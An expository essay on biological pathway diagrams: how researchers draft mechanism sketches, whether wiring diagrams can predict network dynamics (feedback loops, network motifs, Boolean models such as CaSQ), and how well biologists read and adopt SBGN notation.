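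Researchers can use a diagram to propose how a mechanism works. Hardin and colleagues drew a loop in which the *period* gene leads to RNA, the RNA leads to the protein PER, and a signal then reduces PER production. They put question marks where they did not know the signal's source or which step it affected. The signal might come from PER itself, from a substance that PER helps make, or from the fly's behaviour. It might stop the cell from copying the gene into RNA, or from using the RNA to build the protein.

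The question marks showed later researchers what to find out. They found that PER enters the cell's nucleus with a partner protein and reduces the copying of its own gene. Neither protein can bind DNA, so they act on another pair of proteins that can. By 2001, a diagram by Harmer, Panda and Kay included these steps without question marks and had new question marks in two other places.

A reader can follow the 1990 loop mentally. PER builds up and slows its own production, the existing PER breaks down, and production picks up again. The reader can thus predict a cycle from the drawing, although only a mathematical model can show whether the cycle would continue or die out.

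Bechtel and Abrahamsen argue that scientists often sketch mechanism diagrams while developing and testing ideas, even though these diagrams are uncommon in research papers and usually appear there only as the first or last figure. Drafts are better evidence of this practice than published figures, which can't establish it alone.

### What successive drafts revealed

For *Constructing Diagrams to Understand Phenomena and Mechanisms*, Sheredos and Bechtel obtained drafts of two figures from a laboratory that studies a bacterium's circadian clock. The clock depends on a protein called KaiC, which gains and loses phosphates at two sites in a fixed order over about 24 hours. Its four states therefore mark successive stages of the cycle.

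For the first figure, Paddock and colleagues wanted to know which of the four states controls the cell's genes. They replaced KaiC with imitations, each stuck in one state, which stopped the clock at a single time of day. Only one imitation had an effect, lowering the activity of genes that normally peak at dawn and raising that of genes that peak at dusk.

A sketch from December 2012 shows all four states, with lines from the one that matters to the genes. By January, the researchers had dropped the other three. Both sketches leave out RpaA, a protein already known to affect the same genes. Adding it was difficult because the effective imitation had not changed RpaA's pathway. The researchers turned to data from cells that lacked one or both proteins.

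| Missing protein | Dawn genes | Dusk genes |
|---|---|---|
| KaiC | Always high | Always low |
| RpaA | Always low | Always high |
| Both | Always high | Always low |

The last two rows differ only in whether the cell has KaiC. Since KaiC lowers expression of the dawn genes even in cells without RpaA, it must act on them by a route that does not depend on RpaA. The first two rows show that losing one protein has the opposite effect to losing the other. Paddock and colleagues concluded that two pathways work against each other.

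In March 2013, the researchers put the three discarded states back in the drawing, presumably to show where RpaA's pathway starts. They made seven increasingly crowded versions. On 11 April they switched to a much simpler design, with one circle for KaiC's cycle, another for RpaA's, and separate drawings for the dawn and dusk genes. They published this version with minor changes.

Sheredos and Bechtel infer that the researchers started with several partial understandings, each from a different experiment, and combined them only by trying to draw one figure. They point out that the researchers had nearly finished the graphs of their data before the months of redrawing began, and had no trouble producing pictures. If the researchers had already understood how everything fitted together, their struggle with the figure would be hard to explain.

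The drafts are consistent with this account but don't prove it. The evidence for two pathways came from experiments in which proteins were missing, not from the drawing. The drafts show that the figure and the hypothesis changed together, but not which changed first.

The second figure is weaker support. Cohen and colleagues had found that the clock proteins gather at one end of the bacterium at night. They spent weeks trying to show position in the cell, time of day and the state of KaiC on one page. The first author preferred a single-cell version and still uses it in talks, while the others preferred a four-cell version, which became the published figure. They seem to have agreed about the finding and disagreed about how to present it, which looks more like a problem of communication than of reasoning.

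### Whether a pathway is a mechanism

Ross argues in *Causal concepts in biology* (2021) that biologists use "pathway" and "mechanism" for different kinds of causal structure, although many philosophers treat the words as nearly synonymous.

According to Ross, biologists who describe a mechanism have something like an engine in mind. They start with one behaviour of a system and look inside the system for the parts that produce it. They include a lot of detail and use verbs such as "bind" and "splice" that describe how a part acts. Biologists who describe a pathway think of roads. They trace the steps along which something flows, such as a chemical, blood or a signal. They focus on what connects to what and leave out how each step works.

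Ross's clearest example is selenium contamination in San Francisco Bay. Selenium is poisonous in large amounts, and some predatory fish there contained a lot of it while others did not. The difference came from their food. The contaminated fish belonged to a food chain that started with clams, which were high in selenium, while the others depended on crustaceans, which were not. Explaining this difference doesn't require knowing how a fish digests a clam. If the crustacean-eaters had eaten clams, they would have been contaminated too.

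Craver and Darden regard a pathway as an unfinished sketch of a mechanism, and warn against the "vice of chainology", a fascination with the links in a chain at the expense of how they work. Ross replies that biologists don't treat pathways as unfinished. According to a standard biochemistry textbook, biochemists had worked out the whole glycolysis pathway by the 1930s, but probably no enzyme's mechanism is completely known.

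This reply is convincing about the word "pathway", but actual pathway maps don't fit neatly into its distinction between pathways and mechanisms. Ross counts KEGG's maps among the examples and also claims that metabolic pathways leave out enzymes, as road maps leave out traffic lights. But ordinary KEGG maps show enzymes, and an SBGN process description includes even more of the detail that Ross reserves for mechanisms.

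Glennan's main objection is that Ross confuses the world with descriptions of it. A biologist can describe protein production in more or less detail without changing the process itself, so the amount of detail can't make pathways and mechanisms different things in nature.

Glennan also thinks that "pathway" has two meanings. The first is a lasting structure that things travel along, such as a railway or the blood vessels, which is not a mechanism because it does nothing by itself. The second is a journey, a process with a beginning and an end, which Glennan counts as one kind of mechanism. The pathway that turns cholesterol into steroid hormones is an example of the second, since the nodes on its map are stages in a transformation, not places in the body.

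Ross had already objected that if "mechanism" covers every causal structure, it just means "cause". Glennan answers that it does not cover everything, since a road helps to explain a journey without being a mechanism. Ross also thinks such a broad meaning departs from how biologists use the word. Glennan doubts that they have one settled usage and mentions 6.5 million search results for mechanisms in biology, but that number shows only that the word is common. Stronger evidence for his doubt is that Ross and a co-author complained in 2024 about how variably neuroscientists use the word.

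Both philosophers agree that a map of connections can fully answer some questions without any detail about the steps, and this matters more for readers of pathway maps than the dispute over definitions. In the inherited disease phenylketonuria, for instance, a faulty enzyme fails to convert the amino acid phenylalanine into another, tyrosine. A reader of a metabolic map can work out that phenylalanine will build up and that tyrosine may run short. The map does not explain why the enzyme fails or how much phenylalanine will accumulate. Glennan similarly notes that a chart of who met whom can explain how a patient caught a virus, but not why someone else with the same exposure stayed well.

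Ross also shows why a large pathway map explains something only when a reader brings a question to it. Hardin and colleagues chose the parts of their diagram to explain a daily rhythm, whereas the makers of a metabolic map record the available routes without choosing an outcome to explain. An attribution graph starts from one prompt and one output, so it is probably closer to a record of the route taken in one case than to a map of the available routes.

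### What a selective diagram can hide

A diagram that helps its maker by leaving things out can mislead everyone else, because readers can't see what is missing. Konopka and Benzer's actograms are a mild example. Each row covers 48 hours for the normal fly, 38 for the short-day mutant and 56 for the long-day mutant, which is two of each fly's own days. The marks therefore line up, which makes it easy to see that the mutants keep regular time but harder to see how far they drift from a normal day.

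Sheredos and Bechtel themselves report that first drafts contain "biases and oversights", and that early choices are hard to abandon. For example, Cohen and colleagues' first sketch showed one oval bacterium. Their published figure has four bacteria, but the overall layout is still an oval.

They answer that scientists find and correct these faults by redrawing. This is only partly reassuring, because the researchers decide when to stop and readers never see the drafts. Question marks help more because they show readers where the author is unsure, much like SBGN's glyph for an uncertain process. But authors can only mark gaps they have noticed.

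An experiment can also expose gaps in a diagram. *Roles of Diagrams in Computational Modeling of Mechanisms* (Bechtel and Abrahamsen, 2013) describes how Stricker and colleagues built an artificial clock in *E. coli*, based on the one in fruit flies. They drew the clock, turned the drawing into a mathematical model, and used the same drawing as a blueprint for the bacteria. The model had predicted a steady rhythm only under a limited set of conditions, but the bacteria kept one under almost every condition they tried.

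Stricker and colleagues went back to the diagram to look for missing steps and added several, including protein folding and the binding of proteins to DNA, which delay the feedback. The new model closely matched the bacteria's behavior. They chose these steps after seeing that behavior, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. Still, the first diagram had looked complete to them, and they would probably have kept it if they had not built the clock.

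## The case that wiring diagrams cannot show how a network behaves

Stricker and colleagues found the gaps in their clock diagram only because they had turned it into equations, and the results didn't match how the bacteria behaved. Many modellers think this problem is general. Arrows show what affects what, but networks with the same arrows can behave very differently depending on how strong and how fast each effect is.

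### A broken radio

*Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002) makes this argument humorously. Yuri Lazebnik studied apoptosis, in which cells kill themselves. Researchers in the field were publishing about 10,000 papers a year, but they seemed to understand less as they learned more. To find out what was going wrong, Lazebnik imagined biologists trying to repair an old transistor radio with about a hundred components, roughly as many as a fairly complex signalling pathway.

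The biologists open many working radios and sort the parts by shape and colour. Then they remove parts one at a time to see which removals stop the music. One laboratory discovers the aerial and names it the Most Important Component. Another finds a graphite object that some radios need instead, and names it the Really Important Component. Eventually they have a complete list of the parts, the connections and the effects of every removal, which lets them replace a part that has burnt out. But the list doesn't help if several adjustable parts are out of tune, because that fault is "not reflected in their appearance or their connections".

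An engineer's diagram of a radio includes the key value of each part, such as the capacitance of a capacitor, so an engineer can calculate what the radio should do. Lazebnik wanted a similar language for biology, and thought Kohn's maps were of limited value because they had no quantities. The radio diagram is also a wiring diagram, so his objection is to wiring diagrams that lack quantities.

People usually object to comparing cells with circuits because biologists have to discover the wiring first, and that objection applies here too. Lazebnik replied that a formal description shows people what to measure. Biochemists used to calculate how fast a process should run, and when their measurements disagreed, they looked for a missing enzyme. Stricker and colleagues found their missing steps in much the same way.

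### What small circuits can do

Tyson, Chen and Novak (2003), in *Sniffers, buzzers, toggles and blinkers*, replaced the joke with equations. They described small circuits of two to four molecules and named them after what they do when a signal changes:

- A buzzer comes on sharply when the signal passes a certain strength, and goes off again at the same strength.
- A sniffer reacts to a change in the signal and then returns to its old level, as the sense of smell does.
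- A toggle comes on at one strength and goes off at a lower one, so between the two its state depends on its history.
- A blinker oscillates.

The simplest example is the buzzer, which has the same wiring diagram as a circuit that responds gradually. In both, a kinase phosphorylates a protein, a phosphatase reverses this, and the signal sets how fast the kinase works. In the gradual circuit, each enzyme works in proportion to the amount of protein available to it. With the values that Tyson and colleagues chose, tripling the signal from 0.5 to 1.5 raises the phosphorylated share of the protein from 33% to 60%. In the buzzer, both enzymes have more protein than they can process, so they run at nearly full speed whatever the amount. Nearly all the protein then ends up in the form that the faster enzyme produces, and the same change in the signal raises the share from 5% to 91%.

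In the sniffer, the signal S raises the response R directly, but it also raises another molecule, X, which removes R. A reader who multiplies the signs gets a plus along one route and a minus along the other, and cannot tell which wins. The equations are

R′ = k₁S − k₂XR and X′ = k₃S − k₄X

where the prime means "rate of change" and the k's are constants. X settles at k₃S/k₄. Putting this into the first equation shows that R settles at k₁k₄/(k₂k₃), which does not contain S at all. The two routes cancel exactly in the long run, which nobody could learn from the arrows.

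Some of these predictions have held up in experiments. Tyson's group predicted that a toggle controls the start and finish of cell division in yeast, and Cross and colleagues later confirmed it. Elowitz and Leibler built a blinker in bacteria from three genes that repress one another in a ring. The ring alone was not enough, so they also engineered the three proteins to be short-lived, with roughly equal lifetimes, as required by the theory.

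### One loop that can settle or oscillate

A loop of three molecules shows exactly where a drawing stops being informative. X raises Y, Y raises Z, and Z inhibits the production of X. With x, y and z as their amounts, a simple model is

x′ = a/(1 + zⁿ) − x
y′ = x − y
z′ = y − z

The last term in each line is decay. The constant a is the fastest rate at which the cell can make X, and n sets how abruptly Z shuts production down. If z rises from 0.8 to 1.25, production of X falls from 71% to 29% of its maximum when n is 4, and from 94% to 6% when n is 12.

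The loop has one steady state. Nothing changes there, so x, y and z all equal the same number s, and

s = a/(1 + sⁿ)

To find out whether the loop stays near this state, suppose that z rises slightly above s. The production of X then falls by g times as much, where g is the steepness of the production curve at s:

g = a n sⁿ⁻¹/(1 + sⁿ)²

The steady state equation gives 1 + sⁿ = a/s, and substituting this simplifies the steepness to

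g = n(1 − s/a)

This is the loop gain, the size of the correction that comes back around the loop after a small disturbance. Call the small departures from the steady state u, v and w. They follow

u′ = −gw − u, v′ = u − v, w′ = v − w

Solutions of such equations grow or shrink as e^(λt), where t is time. For a solution of this form, the three equations become (λ + 1)u = −gw, (λ + 1)v = u and (λ + 1)w = v. Combining them gives

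(λ + 1)³ = −g

One solution is negative and corresponds to decay. The other two are complex, with real part −1 + ∛g/2, and correspond to oscillation. The oscillation dies away if the real part is negative and grows if it is positive, which happens when ∛g is more than 2. The steady state therefore becomes unstable when the gain g exceeds 8. *Longer negative feedback networks*, a chapter of an open textbook, gives the same threshold for a more general loop.

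The number 8 can also be explained with less algebra. An oscillation keeps going if each correction arrives half a cycle late, because it then pushes in the same direction as the swing it would otherwise oppose. Three steps share this delay equally, so each adds a sixth of a cycle. A step that delays a swing by that much also halves it. Three steps therefore shrink the swing to an eighth, and a gain of 8 restores it.

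If a is 10 and n is 4, the steady level is about 1.53 and the gain is about 3.4, so the loop settles, with each swing about 30% as large as the one before. Raising n to 12 lowers the steady level to about 1.18 and increases the gain to about 10.6, so small swings grow by about 38% per cycle until the loop reaches a steady oscillation. The drawing has the same three molecules and three arrows in both cases.

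Other numbers matter too. With n still at 12, reducing a from 10 to 2 makes the steady level exactly 1 and the gain 6, and the oscillation stops. The number of steps also changes the threshold. Arcak and Sontag (2008), in *A passivity-based stability criterion for a class of biochemical reaction networks*, give the general rule for a negative loop of N steps with equal decay rates, which is that the steady state is stable if the gain is below

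(1/cos(180°/N))^N

This is 8 for three steps, 4 for four and about 2.9 for five.

| Steps | a | n | Gain | Threshold | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 3.4 | 8 | Settles |
| 3 | 10 | 12 | 10.6 | 8 | Oscillates |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 6 | 8 | Settles |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 3.4 | 2.9 | Oscillates |

The last row adds two steps that only pass the signal along. An arc in an activity flow map can stand for any number of such steps, so a mapmaker who replaces them with a single arc may remove what makes the network oscillate.

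Even the gain is not always enough to predict how a loop behaves, because it only describes the response to small disturbances. Arcak and Sontag constructed a three-step loop with a gain of 7.5, just under the threshold, and a differently shaped production curve. The loop settles after a small disturbance but keeps oscillating if all three amounts start 20% above the steady state.

The example is a version of the Goodwin model, which biologists have used since the 1960s to study daily clocks. Because the gain is always less than n, the model can oscillate only if n is greater than 8, as Griffith showed in 1968. Critics have called such values unrealistic. The usual explanation for a high n is that several molecules bind together, but *The Goodwin Model* (Gonze and Abou-Jaoudé, 2013) reports that this rarely gives an n above 3 or 4. Gonze and Abou-Jaoudé showed that a protein with many phosphorylation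 sites could produce a steep enough response. However, their simulations needed the last site to lose its phosphate much faster than the others, and they knew of no measurements that support this. When they made the phosphorylation reactions 10,000 times slower, the oscillation stopped, again with no change to the wiring.

### Network motifs

Even if one small circuit can behave in several ways, certain patterns of arrows might still usually do certain jobs. In *Network motifs*, Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002) looked for patterns that occur much more often in real networks than in random ones. They called these patterns network motifs and found them in networks from biochemistry, neurobiology, ecology and engineering. The random networks in such comparisons usually have the same nodes as the real network, and each node has the same number of edges, but the nodes are connected differently.

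The most famous motif is probably the feedforward loop, in which X regulates Y, and both regulate gene Z. Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon, in *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element*, studied the version in which both routes from X affect Z in the same direction. If Z needs both X and Y, it switches on only after X has been on long enough for Y to build up, but it switches off as soon as X does. Z therefore responds only to lasting signals. This would help a bacterium avoid responding to every momentary change around it.

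The circuit's function depends on how Z combines its inputs from X and Y, which the arrows do not show. If either input is enough to switch Z on, Z starts at once, and the delay comes instead when it switches off, some time after X has stopped.

Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006), in another paper titled *Network motifs*, tested the extent of this problem using a motif called the bi-fan, in which two regulators each control the same two genes. They built a model of about 30 equations and compared five variants, four of them based on circuits in yeast. Each variant received constant signals, hour-long pulses and pulses that arrived one after the other. They found no behaviour characteristic of the bi-fan. One variant passed its two inputs through, another switched on only when both inputs were on, and another needed only one.

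Part of the result is less damaging to diagrams than it looks, because some of the variants differ in their signs and a drawing with plus and minus signs would distinguish them. The strongest evidence comes from two variants in which every arrow is a plus. They differ only in whether a target gene needs both regulators or just one, yet they produced opposite responses. A mapmaker can show that difference with the AND and OR symbols in SBGN if somebody has done the experiment.

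Ingram and colleagues also mention a problem with how researchers identify motifs. When others compared the real networks with random ones that took physical distance into account, the bi-fan became the most common motif in both *E. coli* and yeast. A pattern's rank therefore depends partly on the choice of random networks, which makes it riskier to infer that evolution selected the pattern for a particular function.

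Payne and Wagner (2015), in *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits*, examined all 16,777,216 possible circuits of three genes in a model where each gene is either on or off. These circuits use 104 different patterns of arrows. Payne and Wagner defined a function as a starting state paired with the state in which the circuit comes to rest, or a set of several such pairs. Every pattern had at least 12 functions, and the feedforward loop had 64.

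These totals probably overstate the problem. Payne and Wagner did not separate activating from inhibiting arrows, and they note that doing so might give some patterns fewer than 12 functions. Their definition of a function also leaves out timing, so it cannot capture the delay that the feedforward loop is supposed to provide. Under that definition, three genes with no connections had the same 64 functions as the loop.

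### What the wiring does settle

A wiring diagram can still rule out some behaviours. In *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, Ahnert and Fink (2016) examined which behaviours each of the same 104 patterns allows. The feedforward loop always ended up in a single resting state, regardless of its starting state or the rules its genes followed. A ring of three genes could come to rest or repeat a cycle of 2, 3 or 6 steps. A reader who finds no closed loop among the arrows can therefore conclude that the circuit will not oscillate by itself.

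The drawing also reveals limits on what the three-step example can do. The signs around the loop multiply to a minus, so more X eventually means less production of X. *Longer negative feedback networks* shows that such a loop has only one steady state, so it may settle or oscillate but cannot be a toggle, which needs two resting states. If Y were removed and X raised Z directly, the loop could not keep oscillating for any values of a and n because, as Tyson and colleagues point out, any oscillations in a negative loop of two components die away.

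Some researchers think that these limits also explain which motifs are common. *Dynamic Properties of Network Motifs Contribute to Biological Network Organization* reports that feedforward patterns, which are always stable, are common in real networks, while three-gene feedback loops, which are prone to instability, are rare. But each of the three arrows in a feedforward loop can be a plus or a minus, which makes eight types. All eight are equally stable, so stability cannot explain why only two are abundant in *E. coli* and yeast.

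This defence of wiring diagrams is sound but limited. A reader can use the arrows to rule out some behaviours and list the few that remain, which is useful when nobody has measured the rates. The reader still needs numbers or an experiment to determine which of those behaviours the network shows.

### Models that need few numbers

Modellers can also avoid most of the numbers by using Boolean models, like the ones made from the COVID-19 diagrams, in which each node is either on or off. A rule built from AND, OR and NOT determines each node's next state. Payne and Wagner report that such models have reproduced patterns of gene activity in sea urchin embryos and the daily clocks of fungi and plants.

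In a Boolean version of the three-step loop, X is on if Z was off, Y copies X, and Z copies Y. Starting with everything off, X comes on, then Y, then Z. X then goes off, followed by Y and Z, and the cycle starts again after six steps. The loop has no resting state, so the model always oscillates. That prediction is right for n = 12 and wrong for n = 4. A Boolean model needs no value for n because it treats every response as all-or-nothing, as if n were infinitely large. It therefore works best where the real responses are abrupt.

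### How CaSQ turns a map into a Boolean model

Large pathway maps seldom include rates, so Boolean models are an obvious way to simulate them. *Automated inference of Boolean models from molecular interaction maps using CaSQ* (Aghamiri, Singh and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that converts maps drawn in CellDesigner, the software from Kitano's group, into Boolean models in four steps.

1. It simplifies the map. For example, if an unphosphorylated protein appears only as the starting material for its phosphorylated form, the program deletes the first box and keeps the second.
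2. It replaces reactions with influences. Starting materials and catalysts get a positive influence on each product, and inhibitors get a negative one.
3. It writes a rule for each node. A node is on if at least one reaction that makes it is on. A reaction is on if all its starting materials are on, all its inhibitors are off, and at least one of its catalysts is on.
4. If the user wishes, it removes parts that are not connected to the rest.

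The result is a file in SBML's "qual" format that keeps the map's layout and references. The program converted five maps of 125 to 1,361 nodes in less than six seconds each.

The program's rules in step 3 include a guess that if a reaction has two activators, either one is enough. Aghamiri and colleagues explain that biologists rarely know whether both are necessary, and that a modeller can correct the exceptions by hand. But this choice between AND and OR is the same one that gave two bi-fans opposite responses.

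Like Vogt and colleagues' translation rules, the program also misses inhibition unless the mapmaker drew it as inhibition. In the earlier example, adding U0126 would turn on the U0126-MEK complex but leave MEK on too, so MEK would keep phosphorylating ERK.

Aghamiri and colleagues compared two of the converted maps with models that other researchers had built by hand. The first map describes the activation of mast cells, a type of immune cell. When they switched off the protein Btk or Syk, the automatic model matched the hand-built one, which agreed with laboratory results. But the hand-built model had 18 resting states and the automatic one had 524,288, mainly because the automatic model has many more inputs that can each be on or off. Across the 30 components that both models share, the hand-built model had nine resting states. The automatic model reproduced three of them exactly and came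 within one or two components of the other six, but it also had 43,392 resting states of its own on those components.

The second map covers MAP kinase signalling, including the cascade from Raf to MEK to ERK. For this map, the researchers tried six situations in which the hand-built model gives the expected result.

| Situation | Expected result | Automatic model |
|---|---|---|
| JNK and RAS always on | Cell death, no proliferation | Agrees |
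| RAF, EGFR and AKT removed | No proliferation | Agrees, but has no EGFR to remove |
| p38 and JNK removed, with a growth-stopping signal and DNA damage | No growth arrest or cell death | Agrees, but has no DNA damage |
| p38 and JNK always on | Growth arrest and cell death, no proliferation | Cell death only; proliferation continues |
| ERK always on | Proliferation, no growth arrest or cell death | No growth arrest or cell death, but no proliferation |
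| RAF or RAS always on | ERK on, proliferation | ERK off, no proliferation |

Aghamiri and colleagues count these results as three agreements, two partial agreements and one failure, which is a little generous. In two of the three agreements, the model lacked something the test was supposed to change. Proliferation also stayed off in both tests where it should have come on, so its absence in the first two rows is not strong evidence that the model is right. The failure is serious because the step from RAF to ERK through MEK is the best-known part of the map.

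Aghamiri and colleagues describe the program's rules as preliminary and expect modellers to adjust them. They cite earlier work in which human-curated logical models did better than models whose rules came automatically from the wiring.

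## Whether readers understand and use formal notation

CaSQ would have needed fewer guesses if the maps had shown AND or OR in the right places. These symbols help only if mapmakers draw them and readers understand them. SBGN's designers expected both, and a news release from August 2009, *Launch of the first standard graphical notation for biology*, predicted that the notation would spread rapidly and that biologists would use it widely. Critics say, however, that most biologists ignore it.

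Formal notation could be less ambiguous without being easier to learn or leading to better inferences, just as a legal contract is less ambiguous than a conversation but few people find it easier to follow. People who argue about formal notation often treat these three claims as one.

### Ambiguity

The best evidence that ordinary biological drawings are ambiguous comes from textbooks. In *Arrows in Biology*, Wright, Cardenas and colleagues (2018) examined 1,214 figures in an introductory textbook and found arrows in 632 of them (52%). An arrow's style had little to do with its meaning. A closer study of 230 arrows in a second textbook gave the same result.

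Wright and colleagues listed 73 meanings for arrows and sorted them into 12 groups. The count overstates the problem for pathway maps, because some of the meanings are things like animal migrations and the axes of graphs. But phosphorylation, binding, gene regulation, movement and signalling are each listed separately, and all five could appear on one pathway map. In *Pointing to problems with textbook arrows*, a summary for the Genetics Society of America, Wexler adds that arrow styles were sometimes inconsistent within a single figure.

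SBGN fixes this fault by giving each line ending one definition within each language. The claim that SBGN is less ambiguous is therefore mostly true, with two qualifications.

Vogt and colleagues, who work with SBGN, call its activity flow maps "often ambiguous". "Vague" might be a better word, since these maps omit the mechanism by design.

A symbol with one official meaning can still confuse people. When Freeman and colleagues explained why their own notation, mEPN, has no consumption arc, they quoted a definition in which the arc marks something that affects a process without being affected by it, and remarked that this is true of many enzymes. But the arc is for what a process uses up, which excludes enzymes. The wording they quoted probably contributed as much to the confusion as they did. Still, two of them had also helped write SBGN, so a newcomer could easily misread the symbol too.

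### What arrows suggest without a key

Wright and colleagues also interviewed undergraduates, who found the arrows in selected textbook figures confusing. The researchers had removed the numbered steps from some of these figures, so the students had less help than textbook readers get.

In an online survey, the same team showed people arrows without context and asked what they meant, or named a concept and asked which arrow fitted it. Most people agreed on the meaning of only a few styles, and illustrators did not always use those styles in the expected way.

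In the master's thesis *Framing in Biology*, Liu (2019) repeated the survey with about 2,000 biology students at the University of California, San Diego. Liu asked them to rank their three best answers, whereas Wright and colleagues had allowed only one. The table compares the two surveys on some of the questions on which the original respondents had agreed most.

| Question | Most common answer in the original survey | Wright and colleagues | Liu, first choices |
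|---|---|---|---|
| What does this arrow mean? | Inhibition of a chemical reaction | 65% | 50% |
| What does this arrow mean? | Concentration gradient | 59% | 33% |
| What does this arrow mean? | Multiple steps | 73% | 53% |
| Which arrow shows a concentration gradient? | One particular arrow | 84% | 47% |

Each percentage in the original survey comes from 142 to 189 people, and each of Liu's comes from about 1,000. Asking for a ranking should not change first choices much, so the stronger agreement in the original survey may have been particular to the people who took it.

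Liu's interviews suggest that students try to interpret the arrows in a diagram by comparing them with one another. One student, who could not tell which arrow had which meaning, reasoned that if the solid arrow meant the outcome was certain, the dashed one must mean it was uncertain, "or the other way around".

These results support one of the standardisers' claims, that an illustrator can't expect readers to know what an arrow means without an explanation. They also suggest that SBGN's line endings will mean little to someone who hasn't learned them, although neither survey was designed to test SBGN. *An evidence-based guidance framework for neural network system diagrams* uses the term "semantic transparency" for how well a symbol's appearance suggests its meaning, and most arrows seem to have little of it.

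The participants in these studies were mainly students, whereas SBGN is mostly for researchers. Wexler points out that experts can fall back on their knowledge of the subject. This may be why biologists tolerate ambiguous drawings and underestimate how much trouble the drawings cause for others. Touré, Le Novère and colleagues (2018) similarly observe in *Quick tips for creating effective and impactful biological pathways* that readers of maps in journals sometimes get a long legend but more often rely on context, prior knowledge and assumptions.

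### Ease of learning

Most of the evidence on whether SBGN is easy to learn comes from people who designed competing notations. Freeman and colleagues found that a large number of different arrowheads was hard to remember. Their notation, mEPN, instead places a small node on the line with a letter in it, such as A for activation or I for inhibition. They also objected that most of SBGN's process nodes do not show what kind of process they represent. On a large map, a reader who finds a process node may have to trace long lines to both the starting material and the product to work out what happens there.

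*A logic-based diagram of signalling pathways central to macrophage activation*, published in 2008, describes a map of one type of immune cell. The mapmakers started with the original Edinburgh notation but found it too limited for some concepts and too complicated for others. They switched to a single arrowhead with labelled nodes, which they thought made the map more readable.

Master's and doctoral students drew Freeman and colleagues' maps and discussed them among themselves to find unclear information, so junior biologists can learn mEPN well enough to draw with it. We can't tell from this whether they would have found SBGN harder, because nobody gave a similar group the same task in SBGN.

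At least one study has asked users directly. Mazein (2011), in *Visual Representation of Cellular Networks*, a doctoral thesis from Edinburgh, describes a survey in which people rated several notations for readability, compactness, number of symbols and ease of learning. Such ratings help show which notations people are willing to try, but a person can rate a notation as easy and then misread a map drawn in it. Mazein had also designed one of the notations, and the survey's stated purpose was to validate that notation's advantages.

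### Better inferences

There appears to be no published experiment comparing what one group of readers could work out from SBGN maps with what another could work out from ordinary drawings of the same pathways. The claim that formal notation improves reasoning is therefore untested.

Related experiments show that symbols can change how people interpret a diagram. According to *Ten simple rules to create biological network figures for communication*, people tend to read a diagram with arrows as a sequence of actions and outcomes, and a diagram without arrows as a layout of parts.

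*Do We Need Arrows in Representing an Energy Pyramid?* tested how arrows affect pupils' understanding of energy pyramids, which show how much energy is available at each level of a food chain. The researchers randomly gave 18 seventh-grade pupils a version with or without arrows and interviewed them about it. The pupils who saw arrows gave more explanations of how the system works, but those who knew little about the subject misinterpreted the diagram. An earlier quantitative study by the same team had not found the effects they expected from arrows, so the evidence that arrows help is weak even for energy pyramids. The interviews do suggest that better symbols can't fully replace knowledge of the subject.

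A notation might also improve inferences that biologists seldom need to make. SBGN's designers based their principles on their own experience of developing notations and software, though they noted that many agreed with research on what users need. For *A taxonomy of visualization tasks for the analysis of biological pathway data*, Murray, McGee and Forbes (2017) instead asked seven researchers, from a master's student to a distinguished professor, how they work with pathways. They contrast this with earlier research by Saraiya, North and Duca, in which biologists evaluated existing pathway software. Evaluating existing software can reveal what annoys its users but may miss tasks that no program supports.

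Murray and colleagues derived 11 tasks from the interviews. SBGN's symbols would directly help with perhaps four of them:

- identifying what kind of relationship an edge represents;
- telling the inputs of a reaction from its outputs;
- finding everything downstream of a molecule;
- finding feedback loops.

The other seven tasks depend more on data and software. They include displaying experimental results on a pathway, comparing pathways between species, checking which study supports an edge, and correcting old information. Seven interviews are too few to show how common each task is, but they suggest that a biologist could have good reasons to care more about a database's search functions and references than about the arrowheads in its diagrams.

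### How many biologists use it

*Pathway information extracted from 25 years of pathway figures* (Hanspers, Riutta and colleagues, 2020) is the largest survey of what biologists draw. The researchers searched PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, for possible pathway figures from 1995 to 2019 and found 235,081. A program trained on about 15,000 hand-sorted examples reduced these to 64,643. The researchers checked a random sample of 300 and found that about 94% were pathway figures.

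Hanspers and colleagues estimated that the archive was adding about 1,000 pathway figures a month, and that less than 3% of these came from a pathway database. The 64,643 figures appeared in papers with 216,542 different authors, while WikiPathways, a database to which any researcher can contribute, had fewer than 800. The difference is large even though, as they acknowledge, not every co-author of a paper helps to draw its figures.

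Hanspers and colleagues did not count how many figures used each notation, so their results do not show that hardly anyone uses SBGN. A biologist can draw an SBGN map for a paper without taking it from a database, and a figure from a database need not be in SBGN. Classifying a sample of a few hundred figures by notation would be enough for a rough estimate of how many use SBGN.

Other evidence suggests that few pathway diagrams use formal notation. *Modelling the Structure and Dynamics of Biological Pathways*, a 2016 paper that promotes a formal graphical language, says that most pathway diagrams follow no rules about composition or content. *WikiPathways 2024* describes a newer collection of more than 100,000 figures and reports that authors still publish most pathway knowledge as static images made with general drawing tools. These sources all come from people who want biologists to change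 their habits, but such people would have little reason to understate their own success.

SBGN has done better among database curators and programmers. In 2015, *Metabolomics, Standards, and Metabolic Modeling for Synthetic Biology in Plants* named five databases, including Reactome and BioModels, that offered SBGN maps, and reported that SBGN's website listed more than 20 programs for making or viewing them. The 2009 paper by Le Novère and the other designers has at least 711 citations. But some of the citing papers may only mention the standard, and few people may open the databases' SBGN maps.

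Journals could change this by requiring SBGN, much as publishers helped to establish the symbols for electronic circuits. The 64,643 figures came from 3,453 journals, and probably not many of those journals enforce a notation, given the complaint that most diagrams follow no rules.

Low use does not show that SBGN is hard to read, because authors may have other reasons not to use it. *WikiPathways*, a 2021 report on the database, notes that static images dominate even though free tools for making proper pathway models exist. Authors who are working to a deadline and already have a drawing program have little reason to learn another tool if the journal accepts any picture. They may also want a drawing tailored to the point they are making. In a pilot study of 4,000 figures, Hanspers and colleagues found that no two pathways were identical.

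### Reading figures by machine

The drawbacks of informal drawing are easier to see when a computer has to read the figures. Hanspers and colleagues' program recognised text in the figures and matched it to genes. It found 1.1 million mentions of human genes, with an average of 18.9 genes per figure. Another program found only 3.4 genes per paper in the text of the same papers. More than a quarter of the different genes in the figures were in neither WikiPathways nor Reactome.

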